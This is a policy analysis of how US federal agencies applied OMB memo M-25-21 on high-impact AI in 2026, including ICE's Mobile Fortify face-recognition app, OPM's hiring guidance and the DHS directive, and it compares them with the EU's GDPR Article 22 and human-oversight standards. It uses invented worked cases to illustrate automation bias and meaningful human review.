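| CNA topic | Counterpart in the memo |
|---|---|
| Participation of individuals inside the organisation | Governance board with legal, privacy and civil rights offices |
| Engagement with external stakeholders | Public feedback on high-impact uses; outside experts for the board as needed |
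| Plan development | AI strategy and compliance plan |
| Policy and standards development | Updated internal policies; policy on generative AI |
| Architecture documentation | Only a general duty to document systems and their use |
| Organisational structure and process for governance | Chief AI Officer and governance board |
| Implementation process | Testing, impact assessment and signed acceptance of risk |
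| Compliance, reviews, and audits | Reviews by OMB and by an independent reviewer inside the agency |
| Separation of duties | The reviewer must not have helped develop the system |
| Incident reporting | None |
| Proficiency standards | Training and assessment of operators |
| Human oversight of the use of AI outputs | "Suitable" oversight, with a fail-safe when practicable |
| Alternative processes | None, apart from opting out of some pilots |
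| Appeals | Human review and appeal when appropriate |

The memo's most serious gap is its lack of incident reporting. An agency must monitor its AI for harm and fix what it finds, but the memo doesn't require it to report a failure to OMB, to other agencies using the same product or to the people affected. If two agencies bought the same fraud model and one discovered that it wrongly flagged people with two surnames, the other might never find out. The memo also doesn't give people a general right to have a human handle their claim without AI.

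None of CNA's 14 titles refers to waivers, shutdowns, or a threshold for deciding which systems need stricter treatment. Some of the memo's other practices match topics in CNA's model, such as performance testing in the third domain and risk assessments in the fifth. An agency could therefore use CNA's stages to judge how well established a process is and the memo to determine which systems must have it. But a good maturity rating would not prove compliance, because a single high-impact system without an impact assessment breaks the memo's rules.

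### The Privacy Act and other laws

M-25-21 is one part of the law on federal AI. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents that set AI requirements for agencies. More general laws also still apply, and OMB tells agencies to follow them.

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records about US citizens and permanent residents that an agency retrieves by name or another identifier. It lets people see their records and ask for corrections. When an agency uses records to make a decision about someone, it must keep them accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to that person. If a failure to do so leads to an adverse decision, the person can sue, but can recover damages only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. M-25-21 does not give people this right to sue. A model's score saved in Rosa's file would ordinarily be a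 record about her, with the same protection as the payroll figure.

Amendments passed in 1988 regulate computer matching, in which an agency compares sets of records to check who is entitled to a federal benefit. Before it cuts or refuses a benefit because of a match, an agency must generally verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and allow time to contest it. Exceptions include some tax and law enforcement matches. The rule applies even if the program only compares two numbers, so it protects some people affected by programs that fall outside the memo's definition of AI.

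New services can make it less obvious who holds a record. A second executive order of 29 September 2026 created America.gov, a portal where people will be able to ask questions in plain language and complete some government transactions. Under the order, agencies keep control of their own records and the portal is not meant to become a central system of records about individuals, according to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). If that holds in practice, Rosa would still ask the benefits agency to correct her income record, even if she applied through the portal.

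### When AI material is a federal record

Checking a decision later requires evidence of what the AI produced and how the official used it. The Federal Records Act determines much of what agencies must keep, and the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how the act applies to AI. The National Archives issued the guidance in August 2026, when AI tools provided under government-wide deals already had more than 3.4 million users (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*).

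Whether material from an AI platform is a federal record depends on whether officials relied on it in a decision, used it for official business, shared it with others or put it into an agency system. Using the platform does not in itself create a record. Prompts and outputs that an agency saves and uses officially are likely to be records, as are AI summaries that serve as the official account of a meeting. Notes and search results that an employee keeps only for personal convenience are not.

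In Rosa's case, the model's recommendation would be a record if it were in her file and the official relied on it. If the official had instead pasted her payslips into a commercial chatbot and read the summary without saving it, it would be less clear whether the summary was a record. The official's reliance on it suggests that it was, but the National Archives also advises that an agency has not necessarily received information that is only stored on an outside company's platform. So the official could base a refusal on a summary that nobody can later retrieve.

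Models and code that an agency writes, or pays a contractor to write, are records, but commercial products that it has not significantly modified are not. The agency may therefore have no duty under the Act to preserve the version of a commercial product that produced a particular recommendation. It would need a contract that gives it access to old versions, or at least a log showing which version it used.

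The guidance allows agencies to destroy some AI-related federal records when they no longer need them, and to destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the next record in the sequence. If an agency treated a model's draft refusal as intermediary, it could delete the draft after sending the final letter. A court or inspector general could then no longer compare the two to see whether the official had changed anything. That comparison would be some of the best evidence on whether the output was a principal basis for the decision. The National Archives also expects records policies to protect the legal and financial rights of the people affected. An agency that takes this seriously would keep the recommendation, the model version and the official's reasons at least until the time for an appeal has passed.

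## How US agencies applied the memo in 2026

M-25-21 gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply the seven minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Veterans Affairs, which had 90 such uses in operation, documented all of them. Other agencies reduced their workload by reclassifying tools as not high-impact. At least five departments, including Homeland Security, posted no update. In August the federal personnel office advised agencies that many common uses of AI in hiring would not normally count as high-impact.

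### The deadline of 3 April

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and looked at the inventories of AI uses that the agencies had posted:

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in operation | Filled in all nine compliance fields for each; moved four others back to "pre-deployment" or retired them |
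| Labor | One, which removes personal information from documents | Reported full compliance; had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | One | Reported that safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Two, after it retired a third that had been in a pilot | Had some of the practices in place; listed no appeal process for either use |
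| Environmental Protection Agency | One in operation | Had not met all the requirements; reclassified a records management system as not high-impact |
| Energy | None left in operation | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Unknown, because its inventory gives no risk levels | Reported that it had not had to end any use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated figures | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

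The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses in the first place.

Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do, since some of its tools help staff review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams. Under the memo, the four uses it withdrew no longer have to meet the requirements, but changing a tool's inventory status protects patients only if staff have stopped using the tool. A completed inventory field is also weak evidence that a safeguard works. NASA's spokesperson contradicted the agency's inventory about one system, and most other entries have had no outside check, though the Treasury watchdog did check the Internal Revenue Service.

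Energy's two reclassified uses came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and included Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant for office work, and Copilot Studio. The change is defensible because an assistant that drafts emails is not usually a principal basis for any decision about a person. But staff could also use it to summarise a job applicant's file, and might then base their decision on the summary. The memo's test depends on what staff do with an output, so one classification for a general-purpose product is bound to be wrong for some of its uses.

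The reclassification of Copilot Studio is also the closest thing in the April record to a decision about AI agents. Microsoft sells the product as a tool for building chatbots and agents, so its classification as not high-impact gives the public little information about the agents that staff might build with it. An agent that sorted grant applications, for instance, would be a separate use and need its own classification.

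Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one in force, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned from past work. The Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review. The department had listed the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. The rarity of waivers is unsurprising, since it is easier to obtain a determination that a tool is not high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach.

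A government shutdown had restricted Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, which partly excused its silence. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, did not accept this excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries added that agencies had been working on similar practices since the Biden administration's memo of March 2024.

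The Department of Transportation has since issued its *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), dated 26 August, which binds the department's component agencies throughout the life of an AI system. The policy sets general directives and does not replace an inventory, which would let outsiders see the safeguards on a particular tool.

### Homeland Security's late update

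DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. It had generally filled in the safeguards for its high-impact uses, of which it has more than 50 at various stages, but FedScoop also found a number of changes in status:

| Tool | What it does | Change in the July inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (Customs and Border Protection) | Identity tool for travellers | Downgraded from high-impact without a reason; earlier safeguard entries deleted |
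| Consular Consolidated Database (Citizenship and Immigration Services) | Searches visa applicants' data and uses face recognition to detect fraud | Downgraded; DHS explained that it works as an advanced search function |
| Answer Engine (Transportation Security Administration) | Screening tool | Upgraded to high-impact; appeal process marked "not applicable" |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) | Records and analyses number plates | Moved back to a pilot, though in operation since September 2025; safeguard entries deleted |
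| Real-Time Language Translation (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) | Translates immigration interviews | Listed as deployed, with a start date of June 2025 |
| Hurricane Score (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) | Rated from one to five how likely a person was to abscond | Retired after seven years |

The first change is the hardest to defend because M-25-21 calls for a published justification and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gave none. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that DHS provides less documentation as soon as it decides a system is less risky. Moving the number plate tool raises a similar problem, because the exemption for pilots is meant for limited trials and the tool had already been in use for about ten months.

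The upgrade of Answer Engine shows that agencies can also raise a tool's classification. But the department started using the tool on 11 June, when every high-impact use already had to comply, and travellers stopped with its help have an obvious interest in an appeal.

DHS had made heavy use of determinations well before the deadline. Of the active uses in its January inventory, 51 were high-impact, 108 were not, and 46 were "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that law enforcement was the most common application. Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, estimated that more than 80% of the inventory's risk management fields were empty. This is less serious than it sounds, because about three-quarters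 of the listed uses were not classed as high-impact, and most of their fields could be empty without breaking the memo's rules. Whether the 46 determinations were right is a more useful question than how many fields were empty.

### The personnel office's hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, believes that agencies have been classifying too many uses of AI as high-impact. In a 27 August memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) urged agencies to adopt AI throughout hiring and explained how OPM interprets "principal basis". OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but the memo's views are not official OMB determinations. Each agency must still make its own determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if it conflicts with the memo.

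In OPM's view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. Kupor is careful to add that human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the category. What matters is whether the official's own review of the record supplies the justification for the decision. Agencies must therefore look at what actually happens in the workflow, and a signature at the end settles nothing. The memo applies this test to the common uses:

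| AI use | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and announcements | The official independently reviews, revises and adopts the draft | She adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Checking résumés against minimum qualifications | She reviews the whole application and bases the decision on it | Officials approve the output without reviewing the record |
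| Recommending whom to reject | She records her own conclusion, tied to evidence in the application | Her recorded reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Scoring and ranking applicants | Each score can be traced to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can review how the AI arrived at the score |
| Checking the file before a final offer | The AI only points out paperwork problems, which staff verify | The output influences the applicant's rating, ranking or eligibility |

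OPM also considers statistical analysis of completed hiring generally outside the category, because it is not used to decide anything about a particular applicant. If an agency later uses the statistics in a decision about one person, it has to assess that as a separate use.

Some duties apply regardless of classification. According to MeriTalk's summary, agencies must check that AI-assisted ranking gives veterans the preference the law requires, that applicants with disabilities can use each step, and that staff process data only in authorised tools. They must also keep each hiring action auditable and preserve existing ways to ask for reconsideration.

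### One résumé, screened two ways

Ben, an imaginary Army veteran, applies for a job as a federal budget analyst, which requires a year of specialised experience. He spent three years managing his battalion's spending, but his résumé describes this in military terms, and the screening tool finds no relevant experience.

Suppose the human resources specialist compares Ben's résumé and service records with the qualification standard and recognises his work as budgeting. She finds him qualified and notes the lines that support her decision. For another applicant, she agrees with the tool that the experience is missing and records which requirement the application fails to meet. In both cases the application justifies the decision, so in OPM's view the tool's output is not a principal basis for it and the seven practices do not apply.

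Suppose she has several hundred files to finish by Friday. She reads the tool's sentence about Ben, finds it plausible, enters it as her reason and moves on. The tool's output is now a principal basis for rejecting him, even though a person made the final decision. The agency should have tested the tool, completed an impact assessment, trained her to use it and given Ben access to human review.

The software and the form she signs are the same in both cases, but the agency has to classify the tool before it knows how she will behave. It can only predict this from its written workflow, which will nearly always describe a careful reviewer. OPM's model wording commits an agency to revisiting its determination if tests or audits show that the review is not working as documented, but someone still has to run those audits. Once the agency has decided that approval will not be careless, M-25-21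 does not require monitoring or operator training, two of the practices most likely to expose or prevent careless approval.

### OPM's reasons and the critics' objection

OPM's chief information officer, Starr, explained the policy in a blog post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average against a target of 80, and Starr blames poor incentives for some of the reluctance to use AI. An employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misuse, while someone else in the agency benefits from faster hiring. Many people therefore do nothing, and the applicant waits or takes another job. Starr argues that the job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome of a minimum qualifications check. Software that highlights the relevant lines supports the decision without becoming its basis, as long as the official considers everything.

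Gabe Menchaca, a former OMB official now at the Niskanen Center think tank, told Federal News Network (*OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process*, 2026) that agencies tend to wait for OPM's approval even when they are free to experiment. He therefore called clarifying what falls outside the category "in general, quite a good impulse". He expected résumé screening to be the hardest part. A human or AI doing the first sift can miss something that an expert in the job would recognise, as happened to Ben.

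Anex-Ries also thought the guidance was generally a positive step, but he objected to how it treats applicant evaluations. He told FedScoop that a tool can assess a candidate, summarise the file and make a recommendation, all of which will logically have a large influence on the decision, and still not be subject to the safeguards. He saw the same reasoning in the inventories of many agencies, which do not count a tool as high-impact unless it directly makes the decision.

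The two sides disagree partly because OPM asks what justifies the decision, while Anex-Ries asks what influenced it. A specialist can read Ben's whole application and write reasons based on it, but still read it less generously because the tool had already indicated there was nothing there. Her reasons would satisfy OPM's test. The word "a" in "a principal basis" gives the critics some support. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in an analysis of an earlier DHS inventory that an output qualifies if it is an important factor, even if it is not the predominant reason.

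OMB has not defined the phrase, so either reading could be correct. An advantage of OPM's reading is that an agency can apply it to a document. The critics' reading fits the purpose of the category better, because an applicant suffers the same harm whether the tool's error persuaded an official or the tool made the decision without one. In the EU, human oversight of a system does not change its risk class, so the argument would matter less.

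### Who could check the review?

OPM's memo sets demanding conditions for résumé screening. The tool must identify the documents each finding is based on, the official must be able to open them, and the agency must establish the tool's accuracy through sampling, with particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant. If agencies met all these conditions, the dispute over classification would matter much less.

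The conditions are harder to reconcile with the promise of speed. If 1,000 people apply for a post and the tool proposes rejecting 850, an official who spends five minutes on each proposed rejection needs about 71 hours. If highlighted passages cut this to two minutes, she still needs about 28 hours. Menchaca and Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on improving government, doubted that human resources offices had enough staff to take on new tools. Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026) noted that the guidance followed a year in which the government lost thousands of workers.

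Parts of the memo's wording leave room for a lighter review. The official's justification must ensure that she "would reach the same result" from the source documents, which describes a hypothetical review. For scoring, she may confirm how the tool derived a score from a summary. An agency in a hurry could treat these phrases as permission to check a sample and approve the rest.

An applicant cannot find out which kind of review he had. M-25-21 does not require agencies to tell people that AI played a part, and Kupor's memo creates no enforceable rights. The written reasons do not help much either, because a language model can write a fluent rationale that cites the right lines of a résumé, and an official can adopt it without opening the file.

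An agency could find out fairly cheaply whether a reviewer checks the tool's proposed rejections before approving them. Its software could log whether the reviewer opened each application before deciding, and for how long. A second official could assess a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the tool's output. If that sample showed that 4% of the tool's proposed rejections were wrong, a careful reviewer would overturn about 34 of the 850 proposed rejections. A reviewer who overturned none would almost certainly be approving them without checking. The agency could also add test files with deliberate mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewer caught, so long as no real applicant lost a job as a result.

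OPM could require such evidence. It oversees the agencies to which it has delegated the examination of applicants, and it plans to include AI-assisted processes in that oversight. Under the model text, agencies describe the review steps that make a use not high-impact, and adding a line for the measured overturn rate would be a small change.

In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates. The tool was classified as high-impact, but its testing, impact assessment and independent review were still unfinished when ICE began using it. NBC News reported that month that an error in an AI résumé tool had sent recruits to offices without training, though it is unclear whether this was the same tool. ICE had retired the GPT-4 tool by July.

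### Mobile Fortify in the street

ICE also uses Mobile Fortify, a phone app for identifying people by their face or fingerprints. Officers use it while making arrests, so a mistake can lead to someone being detained before any official has reviewed a file.

An officer photographs a person's face, and the app sends the image to CBP, which compares it with government records. If no face matches, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera and search those instead. According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*, the app can return a name, a date of birth, family relationships, possible citizenship and whether the person may have overstayed a visa. The app also records where the encounter took place. Officers do not give people the chance to refuse, and CBP keeps each photograph and fingerprint for 15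 years, even if the search finds nothing and the person is a US citizen.

At airports, by contrast, US citizens can decline CBP's face recognition when they enter or leave the country, and CBP keeps the photographs of those who agree only until it has confirmed their identity, according to Biometric Update's report on a lawsuit brought by Illinois.

DHS's 2025 *AI Use Case Inventory*, which the department posted in January 2026, dates ICE's use of the app to 20 May 2025 and classes it as high-impact. About eight months after that start date, it still listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, the fail-safe, the appeal process and user feedback as "in-progress". ICE wrote that it would identify the app's potential impacts during the impact assessment.

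ICE was not yet in breach of M-25-21, because the deadline for existing systems was more than two months away. When the deadline came, the public could not tell whether Mobile Fortify had met it, because DHS posted no update until July.

CBP and ICE split responsibility for the technology. CBP owns the matching models and uses the vendor NEC. ICE reported in its entry that it did not train, test or evaluate the models, and its app only displays the results. This arrangement is common in government and does not prevent testing, since under M-25-21 agencies are expected to check how a system performs in their own conditions. A model that works well on a traveller facing a fixed camera may do worse on someone moving in poor light.

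The app also lacked its own privacy assessment. In February 2025 the department completed a privacy threshold analysis, a short screening form, in which privacy officers from CBP and ICE found that the app required both a full privacy impact assessment and a public notice describing its records. ICE instead relied on its 2019 assessment of an enforcement database. Biometric Update argued that this assessment did not fit because it covers biometric data only for people ICE already knows, while Mobile Fortify is meant to identify strangers. In November 2025 a group of organisations protested in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025). The bodies within government that might have objected are weaker than they were. Biometric Update describes the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as virtually incapacitated, and Tech Policy Press reports that the department's civil rights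 office is much reduced.

### Reported errors

The best-documented mistake happened during an operation in Oregon in October 2025. Officers scanned a detained woman, and the app reportedly returned two different wrong names, according to AI Incident Database's *Mobile Fortify*. The conflicting names should have shown the officers that the app could not identify her, though a single wrong name might have persuaded them.

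DHS defends the app as lawful and accurate. The department said in a statement that the app uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian article that draws on the Guardian. A higher threshold accepts only closer resemblances, which reduces false matches but misses more true ones. How well this protects people depends on how many images the system searches. If a system wrongly matched two different people once in a billion comparisons (an invented rate), a search of 200 million images for someone who is not among them would still produce a false match nearly one time in five. 404 Media has reported that the app draws on about 200 million images, which is hard to reconcile with "limited" databases unless each search covers only a small part of them.

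Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that ICE uses the technology in the conditions that produce the most false matches. One confirmed misidentification and DHS's assurance are not enough to establish an error rate. The testing that the inventory listed as unfinished could have provided one.

Some officers have reportedly treated a match as conclusive even when the person produced documents proving citizenship. If the reports are accurate, this is a clear case of automation bias. The stakes are higher than in a benefits office because the person cannot appeal before the arrest.

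### The lawsuits

Nobody can sue under M-25-21 itself, so Illinois and Chicago relied on the Constitution and general administrative law when they sued DHS on 12 January 2026 over its immigration operations in the Chicago area. They argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it. In their complaint, they allege that officers have used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times and have scanned US citizens. They also accuse DHS of rolling back its own safeguards, including a 2023 directive on face recognition, according to Biometric Update. The government asked the court to dismiss the case in March, and Judge Sara Ellis scheduled her ruling for 30 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

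Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS' use of facial recognition against protesters* describes a Maine case in which two Portland residents, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan, allege that agents scanned them and recorded their number plates while they were lawfully documenting arrests. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that Maine court records show how information on people in ICE's files can reach CBP's border screening. The AI Incident Database lists a possible example. In January 2026 a Border Patrol agent near Minneapolis allegedly told Nicole Cleland, a legal observer, that face recognition had identified her. Three days later the government reportedly revoked her membership of Global Entry, which speeds approved travellers through border checks. The timing does not prove a connection. If there was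 one, the match may have been accurate, in which case better testing would not have helped her.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify* describes a separate lawsuit to obtain records about the app. In January, Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to ban the app except at official border crossings. ICE wants to make its face recognition available to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). M-25-21 does not bind local police, so it would be unclear who had to train them or hear complaints from people they wrongly identified.

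### ELITE and the limits of "principal basis"

Another ICE tool, ELITE, was built by the data company Palantir and uses generative AI to extract information from documents such as warrants and criminal records. DHS presumed that ELITE was high-impact but then determined that it was not, reasoning that it produces only standardised address data, which are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals.

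Officers described the tool differently in court. In a case about warrantless arrests in Oregon, one compared it to Google Maps, with points marking people who had an "immigration nexus". That could mean any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, even by people who had since become citizens. Testimony also described the tool's leads as generally "not accurate". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that ICE used it to find areas where many people with an immigration nexus lived.

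Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction on 27 February 2026. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove ICE had made unlawful arrests, because officers had not properly assessed whether each person was likely to escape before the officers could get a warrant. He did not rule on how DHS had classified its software, and ELITE was only one of several influences on the operation. Officers also ran number plates through a database, and the judge found that they had targeted towns such as Woodburn because many farm workers lived there.

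Even so, the testimony undermines the department's reasoning. Officers who use a map of addresses to choose where to wait before dawn are acting on its output, even though an address in a spreadsheet is harmless. OPM's test fits this situation poorly because it depends on a file in which an official has justified a decision about one person, and nobody writes such a file when choosing a neighbourhood. The choice still affects the people who live there, including those whose addresses are wrong.

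### The revised Homeland Security directive

DHS has its own AI rules in addition to the government-wide memo. Its Directive 139-08, from January 2025, introduced a list of banned uses, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. The department revised the directive in September 2026, and MeriTalk described the changes the following month.

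The directive still forbids staff to rely on AI outputs as the sole basis for an arrest, a search, a seizure, a civil penalty or the denial of a government benefit. M-25-21 contains no such ban. The revision clarifies that support functions, such as translation and transcription, do not count as relying on AI. This exclusion is sensible for most purposes, but a mistranslated answer in an immigration interview could decide the outcome.

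The word "sole" makes the ban narrow. It clearly covers an officer who acts on a face match and nothing else. But suppose an officer scans a man's face, gets a match to someone with a removal order and notices that the man seems nervous. The officer can cite both, so the AI output is no longer the only basis for an arrest, even though he would never have made the arrest without it. The ban would do more good if it required evidence that could independently confirm or contradict the identification, such as the documents that some citizens have reportedly shown without success.

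The revised directive also narrows the duty of human oversight. The earlier version required it for AI that affected safety or rights and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. The new one requires it only for high-impact uses. If DHS determines that a tool is not high-impact, the tool is now exempt from the department's own oversight requirement as well as the seven federal practices. DHS had made that determination for 46 tools by January, and its accuracy now matters more than it did before.

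The Chief AI Officer may now waive any requirement of the directive, including the prohibitions. The officer must consult the relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. This power has legitimate uses, since a department that runs border posts and disaster relief cannot foresee every emergency, and a documented exception is better than a rule that staff quietly ignore. But the officer must also promote AI, which creates the same conflict of roles as under M-25-21.

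A waiver cannot override a law, a regulation or government-wide policy. M-25-21 does not prohibit arrests based solely on AI, so government-wide policy would not preserve the department's ban on them. The constitutional and statutory rules on arrests would still apply. In the Oregon case, those rules required officers to judge whether a particular person was likely to escape before they could obtain a warrant. Even a correct face match does not show whether someone is likely to escape.

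## European Union law on human oversight by public authorities

Two EU laws deal with human control over automated decisions by public authorities. The GDPR, which the Dutch regulator enforced against the tax authority, has since 2018 restricted decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require public authorities to have people oversee AI in fields such as benefits, policing and migration, mostly from December 2027. Unlike the US memo, both laws are imposed on agencies from outside, are enforced by regulators, and give rights to the people affected.

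### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit has legal effects. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads Article 22 as a general prohibition, even though the wording suggests a right that each person has to claim. Under the Court's reading, a benefits office can break the rule even if no claimant objects. Article 22 applies whatever the technique, so it covers fixed rules like those in Michigan's fraud program as well as models that learn from data.

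An organisation may still automate a decision completely if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A benefits office can rarely use the first two grounds, because it has no contract with the claimant and someone who needs money for rent cannot freely refuse consent. In practice the office needs a statute, which must include suitable measures to protect the people affected.

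Article 22 gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result when a decision is based on contract or consent. It does not repeat this list for decisions authorised by statute. The legislators wrote in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding, that safeguards should include these rights "in any case", along with an explanation of the decision.

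Member states have used the statutory route differently. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. This would rule out automating Rosa's refusal, because her statute says the department "may" disregard a one-off payment. A separate provision in German social security law requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the program would otherwise miss, such as a note about holiday pay. Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions when carrying out their legal duties and public tasks, unless the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. It could therefore allow a program to calculate an allowance from income, but not to refuse claims because of a fraud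 score.

People subject to a fully automated decision also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the organisation claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This approach would make it harder for a government to refuse to show judges a risk model, as the Dutch government did with SyRI.

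A separate directive covers police and prosecutors when they handle data for criminal matters. It has a similar ban on fully automated decisions, except those that national law authorises.

### The SCHUFA ruling and a benefits office

An agency can try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her, it gave her the score and a general description of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA also argued that only lenders made decisions.

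If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it had not made the decision, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The Court instead ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

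Suppose Rosa's benefits office were in an EU country and bought fraud scores from a contractor. Caseworkers refuse 940 of the 1,000 claims with the highest scores. Other caseworkers then review 1,000 similar claims without seeing the scores and refuse 310. The score accounts for most of the refusals in the first group, so a court could well find that the caseworkers draw strongly on it and that the score is the real decision. If the second group had refused 900, the first group's high rate of agreement with the score would show mainly that the score was good at finding invalid claims. The Court set no percentage, and national courts must judge each case on its facts.

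An agency that runs its own model could argue that the SCHUFA ruling does not apply to it, because the case concerned two separate companies and a private contract. The gap in protection that the Court was concerned about does not exist when the same agency both scores and decides, since that agency always owes the explanation. But the Court also wanted to stop organisations from getting around Article 22, and that concern applies within a single agency too. If officials approve whatever the model proposes, the decision is solely automated in the ordinary sense, whether or not SCHUFA applies.

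Article 22 is harder to apply to a score that only selects people for a check. In the Dutch childcare scandal, a model picked the files and an official then examined each one, but parents who had just applied received no money until the official had finished. That delay could count as a significant effect on a family that could not otherwise pay for a nursery. If it does, the selection was itself a fully automated decision and needed a law to authorise it, whatever the official did afterwards. The question is still open in practice, as shown by the Dutch regulator's request that the tax authority review its selection tools against Article 22.

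### What makes human intervention meaningful

European data protection authorities agreed on the basic standard for Article 22 in 2018. The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. A token gesture does not count. The Dutch regulator's 2025 guide turns this standard into practical questions about the reviewers, the technology and its design, the work process, and the organisation's governance. It warns that time pressure or an unclear screen can undermine a review even if the reviewer is competent and conscientious.

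In its 2025 paper, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls oversight meaningful if the person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions. This is a demanding test, because an office could document every step of a review without making any decision better. Drawing on academic work, the EDPS sets four conditions for effective oversight. The system must let the operator intervene, and the operator must have the information to evaluate its output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

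Poland's job centres formally met the first condition but failed most of the others. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had too much work, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

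The EDPS illustrates the less familiar condition, which concerns intentions, with Robodebt. It reports that many staff processed debt notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Training would have done little to change this, since the staff were doing what their managers measured. An agency that wants its staff to intervene meaningfully therefore has to examine its targets as well as its software.

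Explanations can also help less than agencies expect. The EDPS warns that they usually describe how a system handles routine cases and may not show when a case is too unusual for the system to handle reliably. A fluent explanation can also make a wrong result more persuasive. Rosa's caseworker might read "income exceeds limit by $400", find it clear, and never think of the hardship clause.

### One caseworker's review, item by item

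The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns these ideas into controls that an organisation can tick off. Suppose a model recommends refusing Rosa, and a caseworker called Marta has to review the recommendation. The left column below comes from the checklist, and the rest is invented:

| The checklist asks for | In Marta's office | What it does for Rosa |
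|---|---|---|
| Training that uses known failures | Marta practises on old claims in which the model counted one-off payments as wages | She recognises the $900 as a familiar mistake |
| A plain-language reason for each output | The screen shows the $900, its source and the rule applied | She sees that one payment decided the result |
| A maximum workload and no other tasks during reviews | 40 recommended refusals in an eight-hour shift | She has 12 minutes to open the payslip and read the statute |
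| Express authority to override | Her job description includes it | She can grant the claim without asking a manager |
| A second, independent reviewer for decisions with legal effects | A colleague judges the file separately | He may notice the hardship clause if Marta misses it |
| A way to settle disagreements | A senior official decides if the two differ | The model's recommendation does not win by default |
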